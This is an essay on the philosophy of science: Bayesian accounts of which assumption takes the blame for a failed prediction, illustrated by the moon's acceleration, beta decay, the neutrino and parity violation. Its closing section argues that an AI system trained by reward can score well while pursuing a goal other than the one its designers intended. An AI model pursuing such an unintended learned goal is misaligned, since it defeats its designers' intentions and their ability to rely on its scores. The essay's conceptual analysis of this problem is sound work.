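Papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent. Papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6 per cent, and within five years this rise offset the fall. Among these outsiders' papers, those that later ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations increased by about 38 per cent, while those in the bottom quarter did not increase. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. The growth came from papers that addressed the subfield's central questions but cited none of its work.

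The pattern was similar for sudden deaths and for deaths after a long illness, so preparations by the dying scientists probably don't explain it. Direct control of money and journals doesn't explain it either. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on a panel that judged grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, since the effect was larger where the scientist had been more eminent. The effect also tended to be smaller where close colleagues held influential positions, but many of these differences were inconclusive.

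The study measured papers, grants and citations, not which assumptions anyone held. The economists warn that the newcomers' results did not necessarily contradict what researchers in the subfield had believed, and an index of how far new work displaces old work showed no radical break. The newcomers also published no more overall than before, so their additional work in one subfield replaced work in others. All the data are from the life sciences, and the pattern may differ in fields that depend on a few expensive machines.

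According to Azoulay and colleagues, earlier researchers who tested Planck's remark more directly found little evidence that established scientists are slower than newcomers to accept revolutionary ideas. If a leading scientist's presence protects a field's assumptions, it may do so more because outsiders with different ideas choose to work on something else than because older scientists refuse to change their minds.

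## How probability divides the blame

Popper, Lakatos and Meehl looked for rules about when scientists may protect an assumption from a failed prediction. Other philosophers think scientists don't need such rules, because probability theory already determines how much confidence they should lose in each assumption.

These philosophers are called Bayesians, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. They treat confidence in a claim as a probability between 0 and 1, and revise it with Bayes' rule:

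$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before we see the evidence E, P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(H | E) is the probability of H after we see E. To use the rule, we list all the possibilities, multiply the probability of each by the probability of E if it is true, and divide each product by the total so that the results add up to 1.

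### The moon and the length of the day

Ancient records of eclipses suggest that the moon is gradually speeding up. In 1787 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to explain this with Newton's laws, which astronomers regarded as a triumph for Newton. In 1853 John Couch Adams, who had earlier calculated where to look for Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's work. The corrected calculation explained only about half the effect.

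Astronomers came to blame the assumption that the earth rotates at a constant rate, rather than Newton's theory. The tides slow the earth's rotation, so the days are getting longer, and the moon appears to speed up when astronomers use that rotation as their clock.

The philosopher Jon Dorling published a Bayesian analysis of this episode in 1979 and extended it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). Let T be Newton's theory, A the auxiliary assumption that nothing disturbs the earth's rotation enough to matter, and E the observation that the moon was speeding up. Dorling guessed that a typical astronomer of the time would have given T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6. He treated the two as independent, so the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

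He then estimated how probable E is in each case:

- If T and A are both true, the probability is 0, because together they entail a different rate.
- If A is false, the probability is 0.05, whether or not T is true. Something is disturbing the earth's rotation, but nobody knows how strongly, so there is about one chance in 20 that the effect has the right direction and is within 10 per cent of the right size.
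- If only A is true, the probability is 0.001. Most serious rivals to Newton's theory implied no lasting change in the moon's speed, and theories in which gravity takes time to travel tended to imply far too large a change. Dorling assumed that about one-fiftieth of the rivals, weighted by their probability, would produce roughly the right effect, and that these had one chance in 20 of matching it closely.

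| What is true | Probability before | Probability of E | Product | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T and A | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only T | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| Only A | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The probability of T, Newton's theory, barely falls, from 0.9 to about 0.897, while the probability of A falls from 0.6 to about 0.003. This happens even though the calculation applies the same rule to both assumptions.

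E barely lowers the probability of T because E is almost as probable if Newton was right as if he was wrong. The probability of E is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 if T is true and 0.0206 if T is false. By contrast, E is 500 times as probable if A is false as it is if A is true.

A correct prediction would have had a much larger effect. If Laplace's calculation had been right, so that T and A together made E certain, the same figures would have raised the probability of T from 0.9 to 0.996. An astronomer could therefore reasonably have given much more weight to Laplace's result than to Adams's correction, even though this might look like bias.

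### What a rival theory changes

T started out more probable than A, but Dorling found that this mattered much less to T's escape from blame than he had supposed. The first three rows of this table are his cases, and the fourth repeats the first with one number changed.

| T before | A before | Probability of E if only A is true | T after | A after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
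| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In the second and third rows, A starts out more probable than T but still takes most of the blame. In the fourth row, T falls to 0.36, while A stays at 0.6 because E has a probability of 0.05 whether A is true or false.

The invention of a new theory could move us from the first row to the fourth. The figure of 0.001 is an average over all the ways T could be false. Suppose a physicist proposes a rival that entails E when combined with A, and astronomers give it half of the 10 per cent probability they had assigned to T being false. The average rises to about 0.5. Newton's theory is now probably false, even though the anomaly and the astronomers' initial confidence in the theory are unchanged.

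With these figures, a rival that makes E certain needs an initial probability of only about 2.7 per cent to lower T's probability to one half. This supports Putnam's claim that overthrowing a framework principle takes a rival theory, and it fits the case of Mercury's orbit.

A long series of anomalies can also discredit a theory if some rival predicts them all. Suppose that T faces several failed predictions, each relying on a different auxiliary assumption with an independent probability of 0.6, and that the same one-fiftieth of the rivals would predict all the observed results. The probability of T falls to about 0.75 after five failures and to less than 0.05 after ten, because its defenders must then suppose that ten separate auxiliaries are all false. If no rival did better than T, however, its probability would still be 0.9 after ten failures.

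Dorling thought that such rivals are much easier to find in the social sciences. He used the example of Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Most rival theories gave no reason to expect a decline, so the rise in living standards was close to certain if Marx was wrong. A Marxist who initially gave the theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliaries 0.99 should have lowered the theory's probability to at most about 0.08. Prout's supporters had a similar problem, since an atomic weight of 35.5 is unremarkable if atomic weights can be any number.

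A failed prediction can even make a theory more probable. Physicists tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating currents by checking whether an iron rod starts to turn when it is magnetised. Careful measurements showed that it does, but only half as much as predicted. Dorling argues that the result still strongly supported the theory, because almost no rival theory gave a reason to expect the rod to turn. Physicists later explained the factor of 2 by the electron's spin.

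### Where the numbers come from

One objection is that anyone who knows how an episode ended can choose probabilities that make the scientists look reasonable. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, is unpersuaded by the Bayesian solution and calls it "Dorling's Homework Problem". Hartmann (2024) defends Bayesian methods but doubts that this reconstruction would have impressed Lakatos.

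Part of the objection can be answered. The table shows that T survives across a wide range of starting probabilities, and the figure of 0.05 hardly matters. If the observations had been ten times less precise, 0.05 would become 0.5 and 0.001 would become 0.01, but the final probabilities of T and A would be the same.

The figure for "only A" is a more serious problem, because the result depends on it and nobody knows what it should be. It has to cover every theory that could be true if Newton's is false, including those nobody has thought of. Dorling's one-fiftieth is a twentieth-century philosopher's estimate of how a nineteenth-century astronomer would have bet. With similar figures, an astronomer in 1900 would have confidently and wrongly blamed some auxiliary assumption for Mercury's orbit.

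The calculation therefore describes how a person with certain beliefs should change them, but it can't establish whether the earth's rotation is slowing. Physicists have since investigated that separately by bouncing lasers off reflectors on the moon. They found that the moon is moving away from the earth by nearly 4 centimetres a year, as it should if the tides are slowing the earth's rotation.

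In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a formula that avoids the troublesome number. He asked how much probability T should lose merely because T and A cannot both be true:

$$P(T \mid \text{not both}) = \frac{1 - P(A \mid T)}{1 - P(A \mid T)\,P(T)} \times P(T).$$

For the moon, this gives (0.4 / 0.46) × 0.9, or about 0.78, and the matching formula for A gives 0.13. On this approach, a high starting probability does protect an assumption. If T and A are independent, the odds on T (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) are multiplied by the probability that A is false, which is 0.4. The odds on A are multiplied by the probability that T is false, which is only 0.1.

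Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens had oversimplified the problem. His formula gives the final probability of T only if E provides no information about T beyond showing that T and A are not both true, which they argued is a much stronger assumption than it looks. The moon example supports their objection, because the formula gives T a final probability of 0.78 when it should be 0.897. The formula in effect treats the three remaining combinations as explaining E equally well, but the one in which only A is true explains it very badly.

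Strevens replied that he had wanted to isolate the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting the combination of T and A, not to estimate the total. This is a fair defence of the formula. But a scientist deciding what to believe needs the total, including the part Strevens set aside, which depends partly on how well the rival theories explain the result.

### Why reasonable people keep their core beliefs

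In *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018) applies Strevens's formula to everyday beliefs. He argues that a perfectly rational person could show the same resistance to contrary evidence that psychologists often explain as bias or wishful thinking. The person must start with a strong belief and expect only a few auxiliary assumptions to be plausible. Each plausible auxiliary must also make the surprising observation nearly certain.

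He cites evidence that people do think this way. When researchers showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only some of the time, they inferred that something hidden was blocking it instead of accepting that it was unreliable. Children who believe that every block balances at its middle sometimes say that an unevenly weighted block cannot be balanced.

In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more confident in their original views. Later researchers showed that this need not be irrational. If a reader already suspects that some researchers distort their findings, an unwelcome study can raise that suspicion more than it lowers confidence in the reader's own view.

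Gershman and his colleagues directly tested the role of auxiliary assumptions. People chose between two mines, each with a fixed chance of producing gold or rocks. In one version, a generous tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents with gold, so gold might have come from the tycoon, but rocks always came from the mine. In the other version, a bandit sometimes replaced the contents with rocks. People learned more from rocks in the tycoon version than in the bandit version, as they should. Overall, they also gave gold somewhat too much weight.

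Gershman assumes that if the original auxiliary is false, the observation was practically certain, because only auxiliaries that fit the observation remain plausible afterwards. This seems to use the observation twice, first to select the auxiliaries and then to credit them with predicting it. Suppose that 20 disturbances to the earth's rotation were equally likely and only one of them would produce E. The probability of E if A is false was then 0.05, even though the one remaining disturbance makes E certain. An astronomer who forgot this and entered 1 instead of 0.05 in the row for "only T" would raise the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.994 because of a failed prediction. Gershman's general conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption, since the 0.05 cancels out if it applies equally to T and its rivals. But people who defend a theory with explanations they thought of afterwards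 probably make this mistake often.

Gershman says he has not shown that people are rational. Mandelbaum thinks they mostly aren't, and that they change their beliefs in ways that maintain a "psychological immune system". Researchers can test such claims by measuring how confident people are in each hypothesis before they see the evidence, and how likely they think the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule then determines how confident they should be afterward. In past tests, people have typically used both kinds of information but given them the wrong weights. When Gershman wrote, nobody had systematically tested his account of auxiliary assumptions in this way.

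### How evidence reaches general assumptions

In the moon example, T was specific enough to yield a prediction when combined with one auxiliary. Other assumptions are so general that they only determine what kinds of specific theory are worth considering. *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (Henderson, Goodman and colleagues, 2010) uses *hierarchical Bayesian models* to describe how evidence can bear on such general assumptions. In these models, each general assumption assigns a probability to every specific theory below it, and each specific theory assigns a probability to the observations.

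Suppose that doctors think a new disease is equally likely to be infectious or to come from diet. If it is infectious, it is equally likely to spread through air, water or insects. If it comes from diet, the cause is equally likely to be a missing vitamin or a poison in the grain. The doctors then see a pattern of cases that has these probabilities:

- Air 0.1, water 0.1 and insects 0.4, which is 0.2 on average.
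- Vitamin 0.9 and poison 0.3, which is 0.6 on average.

The pattern is three times as probable if the disease comes from diet as it is if the disease is infectious, so the probability that the disease is infectious falls from 0.5 to 0.25. It falls because the specific versions of the infection claim gave the pattern a lower probability, on average, than those of the diet claim did. The pattern does not contradict the infection claim or any specific version of it.

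Henderson and colleagues show that this can work even when no observation could ever contradict the general assumption. They took points from a cubic curve, added random errors, and compared the assumption that the curve is built from powers of x with the assumption that it is built from waves. Sums of either kind can approximate any ordinary curve as closely as you like, so either assumption could have fit any set of points. With few points, the wave assumption was slightly ahead. As points were added, the correct assumption, powers of x, overtook it.

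An assumption that can fit anything also gains less support from the evidence it fits. Suppose it allows 100 equally probable specific theories, and one gives the evidence a probability of 1 while the rest give it 0. The average probability is then 0.01. A rival that allows only two such theories, one of which gives the evidence a probability of 1 and the other 0, has an average of 0.5, so the evidence favours the rival by 50 to 1. By this measure, the claim that people always maximise something gains very little support from any particular choice it fits.

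Evidence can settle a general theory before the specific ones under it, although people often assume the reverse. In a simulation that Henderson and colleagues describe, a program had to work out which of 16 conditions caused which others. After only 20 examples, it had learned that diseases cause symptoms and not the reverse, but it could not yet identify the individual links. Many weak hints about particular links had added up to strong evidence about the general pattern. The program then used this pattern to find the links with far fewer errors than a program without it.

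These models can also give a small probability to specific theories that nobody has thought of yet, such as a network with an undiscovered disease in it, because a general assumption can serve as a rule for generating them. But someone still has to choose the general assumptions at the top of the model. If the truth lies outside all of them, even the most probable theory in the model will be wrong.

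### When no evidence can count against an assumption

So far, every assumption has been able to lose some probability. Under two conditions, evidence cannot lower an assumption's probability at all.

The first way an assumption can become immune is by starting with a probability of exactly 1. Its negation then has a probability of 0, and multiplying 0 by anything leaves it at 0. A probability very close to 1 doesn't have this effect. Suppose someone gives an assumption odds of a million to one in its favour, then sees evidence that is ten million times as probable if the assumption is false. The odds fall to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. Someone who started at exactly 1 would still be at 1. This immunity comes from a decision, since neither logic nor evidence requires anyone to be completely certain of a claim about the world.

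The second condition is that every hypothesis under comparison includes the assumption, as when two rival theories both rely on the conservation of energy. Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that mathematics meets this condition. He was responding to an argument, associated with Quine and Putnam, that we should believe in numbers for the same reason we believe in electrons, which is that our best scientific theories need them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* explains that this argument relies partly on holism, the view that evidence supports whole theories, including the mathematics in them.

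Sober objected that evidence favours one hypothesis over another. If two theories of gravity, G1 and G2, both use the same mathematics M, an observation E favours G1 to the extent that

$$\frac{P(E \mid G_1 \text{ and } M)}{P(E \mid G_2 \text{ and } M)}$$

is greater than 1. M is on both sides of the comparison, so even a very large ratio leaves the standing of M untouched.

Sober's argument also works in reverse. If scientists never let a failed prediction count against mathematics, they shouldn't let a successful one count in its favour. For example, a litre of water mixed with a litre of alcohol makes noticeably less than two litres. Scientists conclude that the volumes of these liquids don't add when mixed, and they don't doubt that 1 + 1 = 2. A litre of water added to another litre of water does make two litres, but that isn't evidence for arithmetic either.

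This kind of protection depends on which hypotheses people compare, unlike the protection that comes from a starting probability of 1. Euclidean geometry lost it once physicists could include in the comparison a theory of gravity that didn't assume Euclidean geometry. The orbit of Mercury then became evidence against Euclidean space.

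## When to give up a protected assumption

Physicists in the 1920s took for granted that energy is conserved in every process and that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right. The electrons that nuclei emit in beta decay later gave them reasons to doubt both assumptions. They were right to keep energy conservation and to give up left-right symmetry.

Conservation of energy and conservation of parity are equally general assumptions. In *Parity*, Forman (1982) explains that every conserved quantity in physics corresponds to a change of viewpoint that makes no difference to physical processes. For energy, the change is a shift in time, because an experiment should give the same result tomorrow as today. For *parity*, the quantity that corresponds to left-right symmetry, the change is reflection in a mirror. Generality therefore does not explain why only one of the two assumptions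 survived.

### Where the energy went

When nuclei of one substance emit alpha particles, the particles all have the same energy. Physicists expected the same of the electrons in beta decay:

- Core: Energy conservation holds in every decay.
- A1: All nuclei of one substance have the same energy before the decay, and the same lower energy after it.
- A2: Only the electron leaves the nucleus.
- A3: The electron loses no energy on its way to the detector.
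- O: So the detected electrons all have the same energy.

In 1914 James Chadwick found that O is false. The electrons from one substance have a continuous range of energies up to some maximum.

Franklin shows in *The Prehistory of the Neutrino* that earlier evidence for O had been circular. In 1906 Heinrich Schmidt found that each added layer of material stopped about the same fraction of the electrons. Physicists concluded that the electrons had equal energies, because they assumed that electrons of equal energy behave this way. Nobody checked this assumption until 1909, when William Wilson selected electrons of a single speed and found that each layer stopped about the same number, not the same fraction. He later showed that electrons of mixed speeds produce Schmidt's pattern.

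After Chadwick's result, the physicist Lise Meitner blamed A3. She suggested in 1922 that the electrons start with equal energies and then lose different amounts, for example by giving off gamma rays or hitting other electrons in the atom. Charles Ellis and William Wooster objected in 1925 that radium E, a form of bismuth, has a continuous spectrum but emits no gamma rays. If its electrons lost energy by knocking others out of the atom, each decay should release several electrons, but experimenters had found only one.

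Meitner could still have thought of another way for electrons to lose energy, so Ellis and Wooster (1927), in *The average energy of disintegration of radium E*, tested A3 by a method that did not depend on how the loss happened. They measured the heat from radium E in a calorimeter with walls thick enough to stop the electrons. If every electron starts with the maximum energy and loses some on the way out, the calorimeter also absorbs the lost energy as heat, and the heat per decay equals the maximum. If the electrons start with different energies, the heat per decay equals their average energy.

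Radium E turns into polonium, which also gives off heat. But radium E halves about every 5 days and polonium about every 139, so Ellis and Wooster could separate the two by following how the heat changed over time. Each polonium decay releases 5.3 million electronvolts, which gave them a known quantity to compare with. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt.)

| Radium E | Electronvolts per decay |
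| --- | --- |
| Maximum electron energy | 1,050,000 |
| Average electron energy, measured by ionisation | 390,000 ± 60,000 |
| Heat, Ellis and Wooster (1927) | 344,000 ± 40,000 |
| Heat, Meitner and Orthmann (1930) | 337,000 ± 20,000 |

The heat matched the average and was far below the maximum. Gamma rays could still have carried the rest of the energy out through the walls, a possibility Ellis and Wooster had considered, according to *James Chadwick* (2020). Meitner and Wilhelm Orthmann repeated the experiment with better apparatus, and Meitner found no such rays. She wrote to Ellis that he had been right and added, "But I do not understand this result at all."

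The calorimeter measurement relied on energy conservation too, because Ellis and Wooster assumed that an electron's energy turns into an equal amount of heat. This was not circular, because physicists doubted energy conservation only in the decay itself, not when an electron slows down in metal. A1 was also hard to give up, because alpha and gamma rays have sharply defined energies, which suggests that nuclei do too. That left the core and A2 as the assumptions physicists could consider giving up.

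### Bohr's answer and Pauli's

Bohr blamed the core assumption and suggested that energy is conserved only on average, over many decays. He had made a similar suggestion about light and electrons in 1924, during the dispute with Einstein that Klein examines in *The First Phase of the Bohr-Einstein Dialogue*. After that earlier suggestion, experimenters found that energy and momentum are conserved in single collisions between X-rays and electrons.

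But nobody had shown this for beta decay, and the theory of the nucleus had other problems. Brown explains in *The idea of the neutrino* that Bohr and Werner Heisenberg thought the nucleus might need a new kind of physics, just as the atom had needed quantum mechanics.

Pauli blamed A2. In his *Open letter to the group of radioactive people* (December 1930), he proposed as a "desperate remedy" that a light, electrically neutral particle leaves the nucleus together with the electron, and that the two share a fixed amount of energy in varying proportions. He admitted that physicists would probably have seen such particles already if they existed, and he did not dare to publish the idea.

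The proposal was less ad hoc than it sounds, because Pauli used the same particle to solve a second problem. At the time, physicists thought that a nitrogen nucleus consisted of 14 protons and 7 electrons. Each of these 21 particles has a spin of ½, and an odd number of such particles can't have a whole-number total spin. But the measured spin of the nitrogen nucleus is 1. Adding seven of Pauli's particles would bring the number to 28, which is even. The proposal lost this support after Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, because a nitrogen nucleus turned out to contain 7 protons and 7 neutrons, also an even number, and none of Pauli's particles.

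Pauli thought the top end of the energy spectrum would decide between him and Bohr. If the electron shares a fixed amount of energy with another particle, it can never have more than that amount, so the spectrum should stop sharply. If energy conservation holds only on average, a few electrons might have arbitrarily high energies, so the spectrum should trail off.

In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott proposed that the spectrum does stop sharply, and that the maximum is the energy difference between the nucleus before the decay and the nucleus after it. They could check this with a form of bismuth that turns into lead by two routes, emitting either an alpha particle and then an electron, or the reverse. Both routes start and end with the same nuclei, so they should release the same total energy. They do if we use the electron's maximum energy and include any gamma rays. By modern figures, both totals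 are about 11.2 million electronvolts.

This was a serious problem for Bohr. A radium E nucleus loses 1,050,000 electronvolts in each decay, but the electron carries away only 390,000 on average. Without another particle, energy conservation fails even on average. At a conference that year, Pauli added that energy would always disappear in beta decay and never appear, which he found unacceptable. He also saw no reason why electric charge conservation, which does hold in beta decay, should be more fundamental than energy conservation.

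Soon afterwards Enrico Fermi, who had named the particle the *neutrino*, published a theory in which the nucleus creates the electron and the neutrino at the moment of decay, and physicists could use it to calculate the shape of the spectrum. An alternative theory without energy conservation still received as much time as Fermi's at a conference in London in 1934, but Bohr withdrew his doubts about energy conservation in 1936.

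In 1934, before anyone had detected a neutrino, Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that one could pass through about $10^{16}$ kilometres of matter, or roughly a thousand light-years. They concluded that there was "no practically possible way of observing the neutrino" (quoted in *Supernova Model Discrimination with Hyper-Kamiokande*, 2020). But this distance is an average, and a few neutrinos out of a very large number will hit something much sooner. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan placed a detector next to a nuclear reactor, where more than ten trillion neutrinos passed through each square centimetre every second, and recorded about three an hour. They announced the detection in June 1956, nearly 26 years after Pauli proposed the particle.

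### Two particles that seemed to be one

That same month, Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang submitted a paper about the other assumption. Physicists assign each particle a parity of +1 or −1, which describes how it behaves under reflection. The parity of a group of particles depends on the product of its members' parities. If the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right, no process changes the total parity.

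Two particles called theta and tau had the same mass and the same lifetime, as far as anyone could measure. But theta decayed into two pions, and tau into three. A pion has a parity of −1. In the simplest case, where the particles have no spin, the parity after the decay is

$$(-1)^2 = +1 \text{ for theta,} \qquad (-1)^3 = -1 \text{ for tau.}$$

If parity is conserved, theta and tau had different parities before they decayed, just as their decay products did, so they were different particles. It would then be a remarkable coincidence that they were alike in everything else.

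Lee and Yang had first tried to keep parity conservation. Earlier in 1956 they suggested that particles of this family come in pairs with opposite parities. *The Weak Force* (2009) calls this kind of solution "a bit contrived", but the suggestion was testable because it implied that other particles, such as the lambda, also come in pairs.

Lee and Yang (1956) then examined the evidence for parity conservation in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*. They found very good evidence that it holds for electromagnetism and for the strong force, which binds nuclei together. Physicists had used it successfully to work out which changes of state an atom or a nucleus can undergo. But theta, tau and the nuclei in beta decay all decay through the weak force, for which parity conservation was "only an extrapolated hypothesis unsupported by experimental evidence".

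This was surprising, because physicists had published many experiments on beta decay. Lee and Yang explained why none of them had tested parity. In a simplified version of their calculation, the weak force has a part of strength C that respects mirror symmetry and a part of strength C′ that does not. Experimenters had measured quantities, such as the energy spectrum, that depend only on $C^2 + C'^2$.

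| C | C′ | $C^2 + C'^2$ | $C \times C'$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.48 |

Parity conservation holds in the first row and is badly violated in the second, but an experimenter who measures only the sum of squares gets the same result in both. The product of C and C′ affects only measurements of quantities that change sign in a mirror, and nobody had measured such a quantity.

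Very precise measurements of other forces did not help either. The most sensitive test, on neutrons, had shown that any mixing of states with opposite parities was below about 3 parts in 10 trillion. But a weak force that violated parity would produce a mixing of only about one part in $10^{24}$, hundreds of billions of times below that limit.

Parity conservation looked well confirmed in weak interactions because physicists assumed it in their calculations and the calculations worked. But they would have worked equally well without it. The assumption was like the moon's copper core in the enlarged gas theory, except that physicists could find an experiment in which parity conservation mattered.

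### The cobalt experiment

The simplest test that Lee and Yang proposed was to line up the spins of radioactive nuclei and count the electrons that come out in each direction. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose that nuclei spinning anticlockwise, as seen from above, emit most of their electrons downwards.
2. In an upright mirror, the nuclei spin clockwise and most of the electrons still go downwards.
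3. If mirror symmetry holds, real nuclei that spin clockwise must also emit most of their electrons downwards.
4. But we can get clockwise nuclei by turning the whole apparatus upside down, and then most of the electrons go upwards.
5. Steps 3 and 4 conflict, so if mirror symmetry holds, equal numbers go up and down.

*Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) describes the test, which used cobalt-60. The physicists grew a thin layer containing cobalt on a crystal. Heat makes nuclei point in random directions, so they cooled the layer to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and lined up the spins with a magnetic field. A counter two centimetres above the layer recorded electrons, and two others recorded gamma rays, whose pattern showed how well the spins were lined up. Reversing the field let the physicists compare the two directions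 of spin without moving the counters.

They found that many more electrons came out opposite to the spin than along it. Their rough estimate corresponds to at least 60 per cent in the opposite direction and at most 40 per cent along the spin. The difference faded over about six minutes as the crystal warmed up, at the same rate as the spins became random, which they tracked using the gamma rays.

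Wu and colleagues also checked the auxiliary assumptions. A distorted magnetic field might have bent the electrons' paths, so they repeated the test with the same magnets but put cobalt on a plastic disk, where it did not get cold enough for the spins to line up. The difference disappeared. They also ruled out magnetism left over from the cooling process, and confirmed that neither the field nor the cold was disturbing the counter.

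This result was close to a direct refutation of parity conservation. Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich confirmed the result almost at once with a different particle, the muon, and entirely different equipment.

The result surprised Pauli. He had written that he did not believe "that the Lord is a weak left-hander", and according to APS's *October 1956* (2022), news of Wu's first data came two days later. He had been right to trust a conservation law in 1930, but he had no evidence for parity in weak interactions comparable to the sharp upper limit of the beta spectrum.

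Even after this experiment, it was logically possible to keep mirror symmetry. Lee and Yang had already described how the laws could still be symmetrical: there might be right-handed and left-handed protons, with one kind far more common in our part of the universe. This idea was testable, since it implied, for example, that collisions could create the rarer kind, but nobody has found such protons.

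### Five questions about a protected assumption

The two cases suggest five questions to ask before giving up a protected assumption:

| Question | Energy conservation in beta decay | Parity conservation in weak interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did past successes depend on the assumption? | Yes in other processes, including single collisions; in beta decay, only from 1933 | Yes for other forces; never for the weak force |
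| Has anyone tested the auxiliary assumptions separately? | By 1930, energy loss on the way out, but not whether only the electron leaves | Only partly for theta and tau; thoroughly for cobalt |
| Is there a test whose result would differ if the assumption were false? | Yes, the upper end of the spectrum | None that anyone had done before Wu's |
| Is there a definite rival? | Hardly; Bohr's idea did not fix a spectrum | Yes from 1956, with a known pattern to look for |
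| Does the rescue predict something new, and has the prediction come true? | Yes, first the sharp limit and later the neutrino itself | It predicted more pairs of particles, which nobody found |

An assumption's past successes are a useful guide only if they involve the kind of process in doubt. Both assumptions had excellent records in physics as a whole. Lee and Yang examined the evidence for several conservation laws in processes involving the weak force. They concluded that the conservation of energy, momentum and electric charge "all appear to be inviolate" there, but found no evidence that parity was conserved.

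By this standard, Bohr had a reasonable case in 1930. Energy conservation in beta decay was also an extrapolation then, and the only direct evidence seemed to contradict it. It was a somewhat safer extrapolation than parity conservation, because experimenters had checked energy conservation in many more kinds of process.

Testing the auxiliary assumptions can mislead people if they leave one out. Each time Ellis, Wooster and Meitner ruled out a way for the electron to lose energy, the case against energy conservation grew stronger, even though energy is conserved. The false assumption was A2, which hardly anyone thought to question because physicists were reluctant to add to the two known particles of matter. Chemists had been in the same position with chlorine before they knew about isotopes. A physicist in 1930 could at least have written out the premises and noticed that nobody had tested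 A2.

Bohr's idea also shows why a rival assumption needs to make definite predictions. His idea that energy is conserved only on average allowed almost any spectrum, so the spectrum that physicists found gave it little support. By contrast, Lee and Yang predicted that the number of electrons cobalt emits at an angle θ to the spin would vary as 1 + α cos θ, with α equal to zero if parity is conserved. They did not predict the size of α, but experimenters knew exactly what to measure.

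Judging the quality of the rescue means applying both Poincaré's test of whether a principle still helps people predict anything and Lakatos's requirement that some of the new predictions come true. It is easy to overrate this criterion in hindsight. Early in 1931, Pauli's particle looked worse than the pairs of particles that Lee and Yang proposed 25 years later. Pauli himself thought that someone would already have seen it if it existed. In his first version the particle was magnetic, and in 1932 Frank Carlson and Robert Oppenheimer found no experimental evidence for such a particle. Pauli dropped the magnetism and kept the particle, which could have seemed like a typical evasion.

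### What physicists could know at the time

It usually becomes clear only afterwards whether an attempt to rescue an assumption has succeeded. Nobody in 1930 could know that the neutrino existed or that experimenters would one day have reactors, and nobody in early 1956 could know whether the particles related to theta and tau came in pairs. Someone who has to decide sooner can only ask whether the rescue makes predictions and how the first of them have turned out.

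In 1930, physicists had good reason to keep using energy conservation while taking seriously Bohr's proposal that it might fail in beta decay. By 1934, the upper limit of the beta spectrum and Fermi's theory had made keeping energy conservation a much better choice than giving it up. Physicists were right not to wait another 22 years for the neutrino to be detected.

Physicists could have asked the most useful question about parity conservation, whether their experiments tested it, much earlier. To find out whether an experiment tests an assumption, we calculate what its result would have been if the assumption were false. This needs no new data and no knowledge of how the dispute will end. Once Fermi had published his theory, physicists could have added terms that violate parity and seen that the usual measurements came out the same. The method for lining up cobalt nuclei was available by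 1953. *The Weak Force* quotes Yang's Nobel lecture, in which he called it "very startling" that people had believed in parity conservation in weak interactions for so long without experimental support.

Before Wu's experiment, the five questions gave physicists a reason to test parity conservation, but not yet a reason to reject it. Lee and Yang wrote that the puzzle of the theta and tau particles might be taken as a sign that parity conservation fails, but that physicists knew too little about these particles to take the argument seriously. They treated the puzzle as a reason to look for a test.

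## The assumption that reward tracks the intended goal

The success of calculations about beta decay for more than twenty years was no evidence that parity was conserved, because the calculations would have come out right either way. Developers of AI systems can make a similar mistake when they train a system to score well and conclude from its high score that it is pursuing the goal they intended. It might have scored just as well while pursuing something else.

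Many AI systems learn partly by *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward. The system plays a game, writes a program or answers a question, and a scoring procedure gives the result a number, the *reward signal*. The scoring procedure may be a line of code, a set of automatic tests, or another AI system trained to predict which answers people like. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the process repeats many times. The designers choose the reward with an *intended goal* in mind. The *learned goal* is whatever the system pursues after training.

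The top-level assumption is that the reward signal tracks the intended goal. It combines three claims:

- Expression: The intended goal can be expressed as a reward.
- Specification: The reward that the designers chose expresses it.
- Learning: A system trained on a reward comes to pursue what the reward measures.

Designers combine these claims with the auxiliary assumption that the system is capable enough, and deduce that the system will do what they want in a new situation. If it doesn't, at least one of the premises is false, but anyone who wants to defend one premise can blame another.

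### Expressing a goal as a reward

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed what is now called the *reward hypothesis*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes it as saying that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. This is an all-and-some statement (for every goal there is some suitable reward), so a designer who tries fifty rewards for a goal without success has not refuted it, because an untried reward might work.

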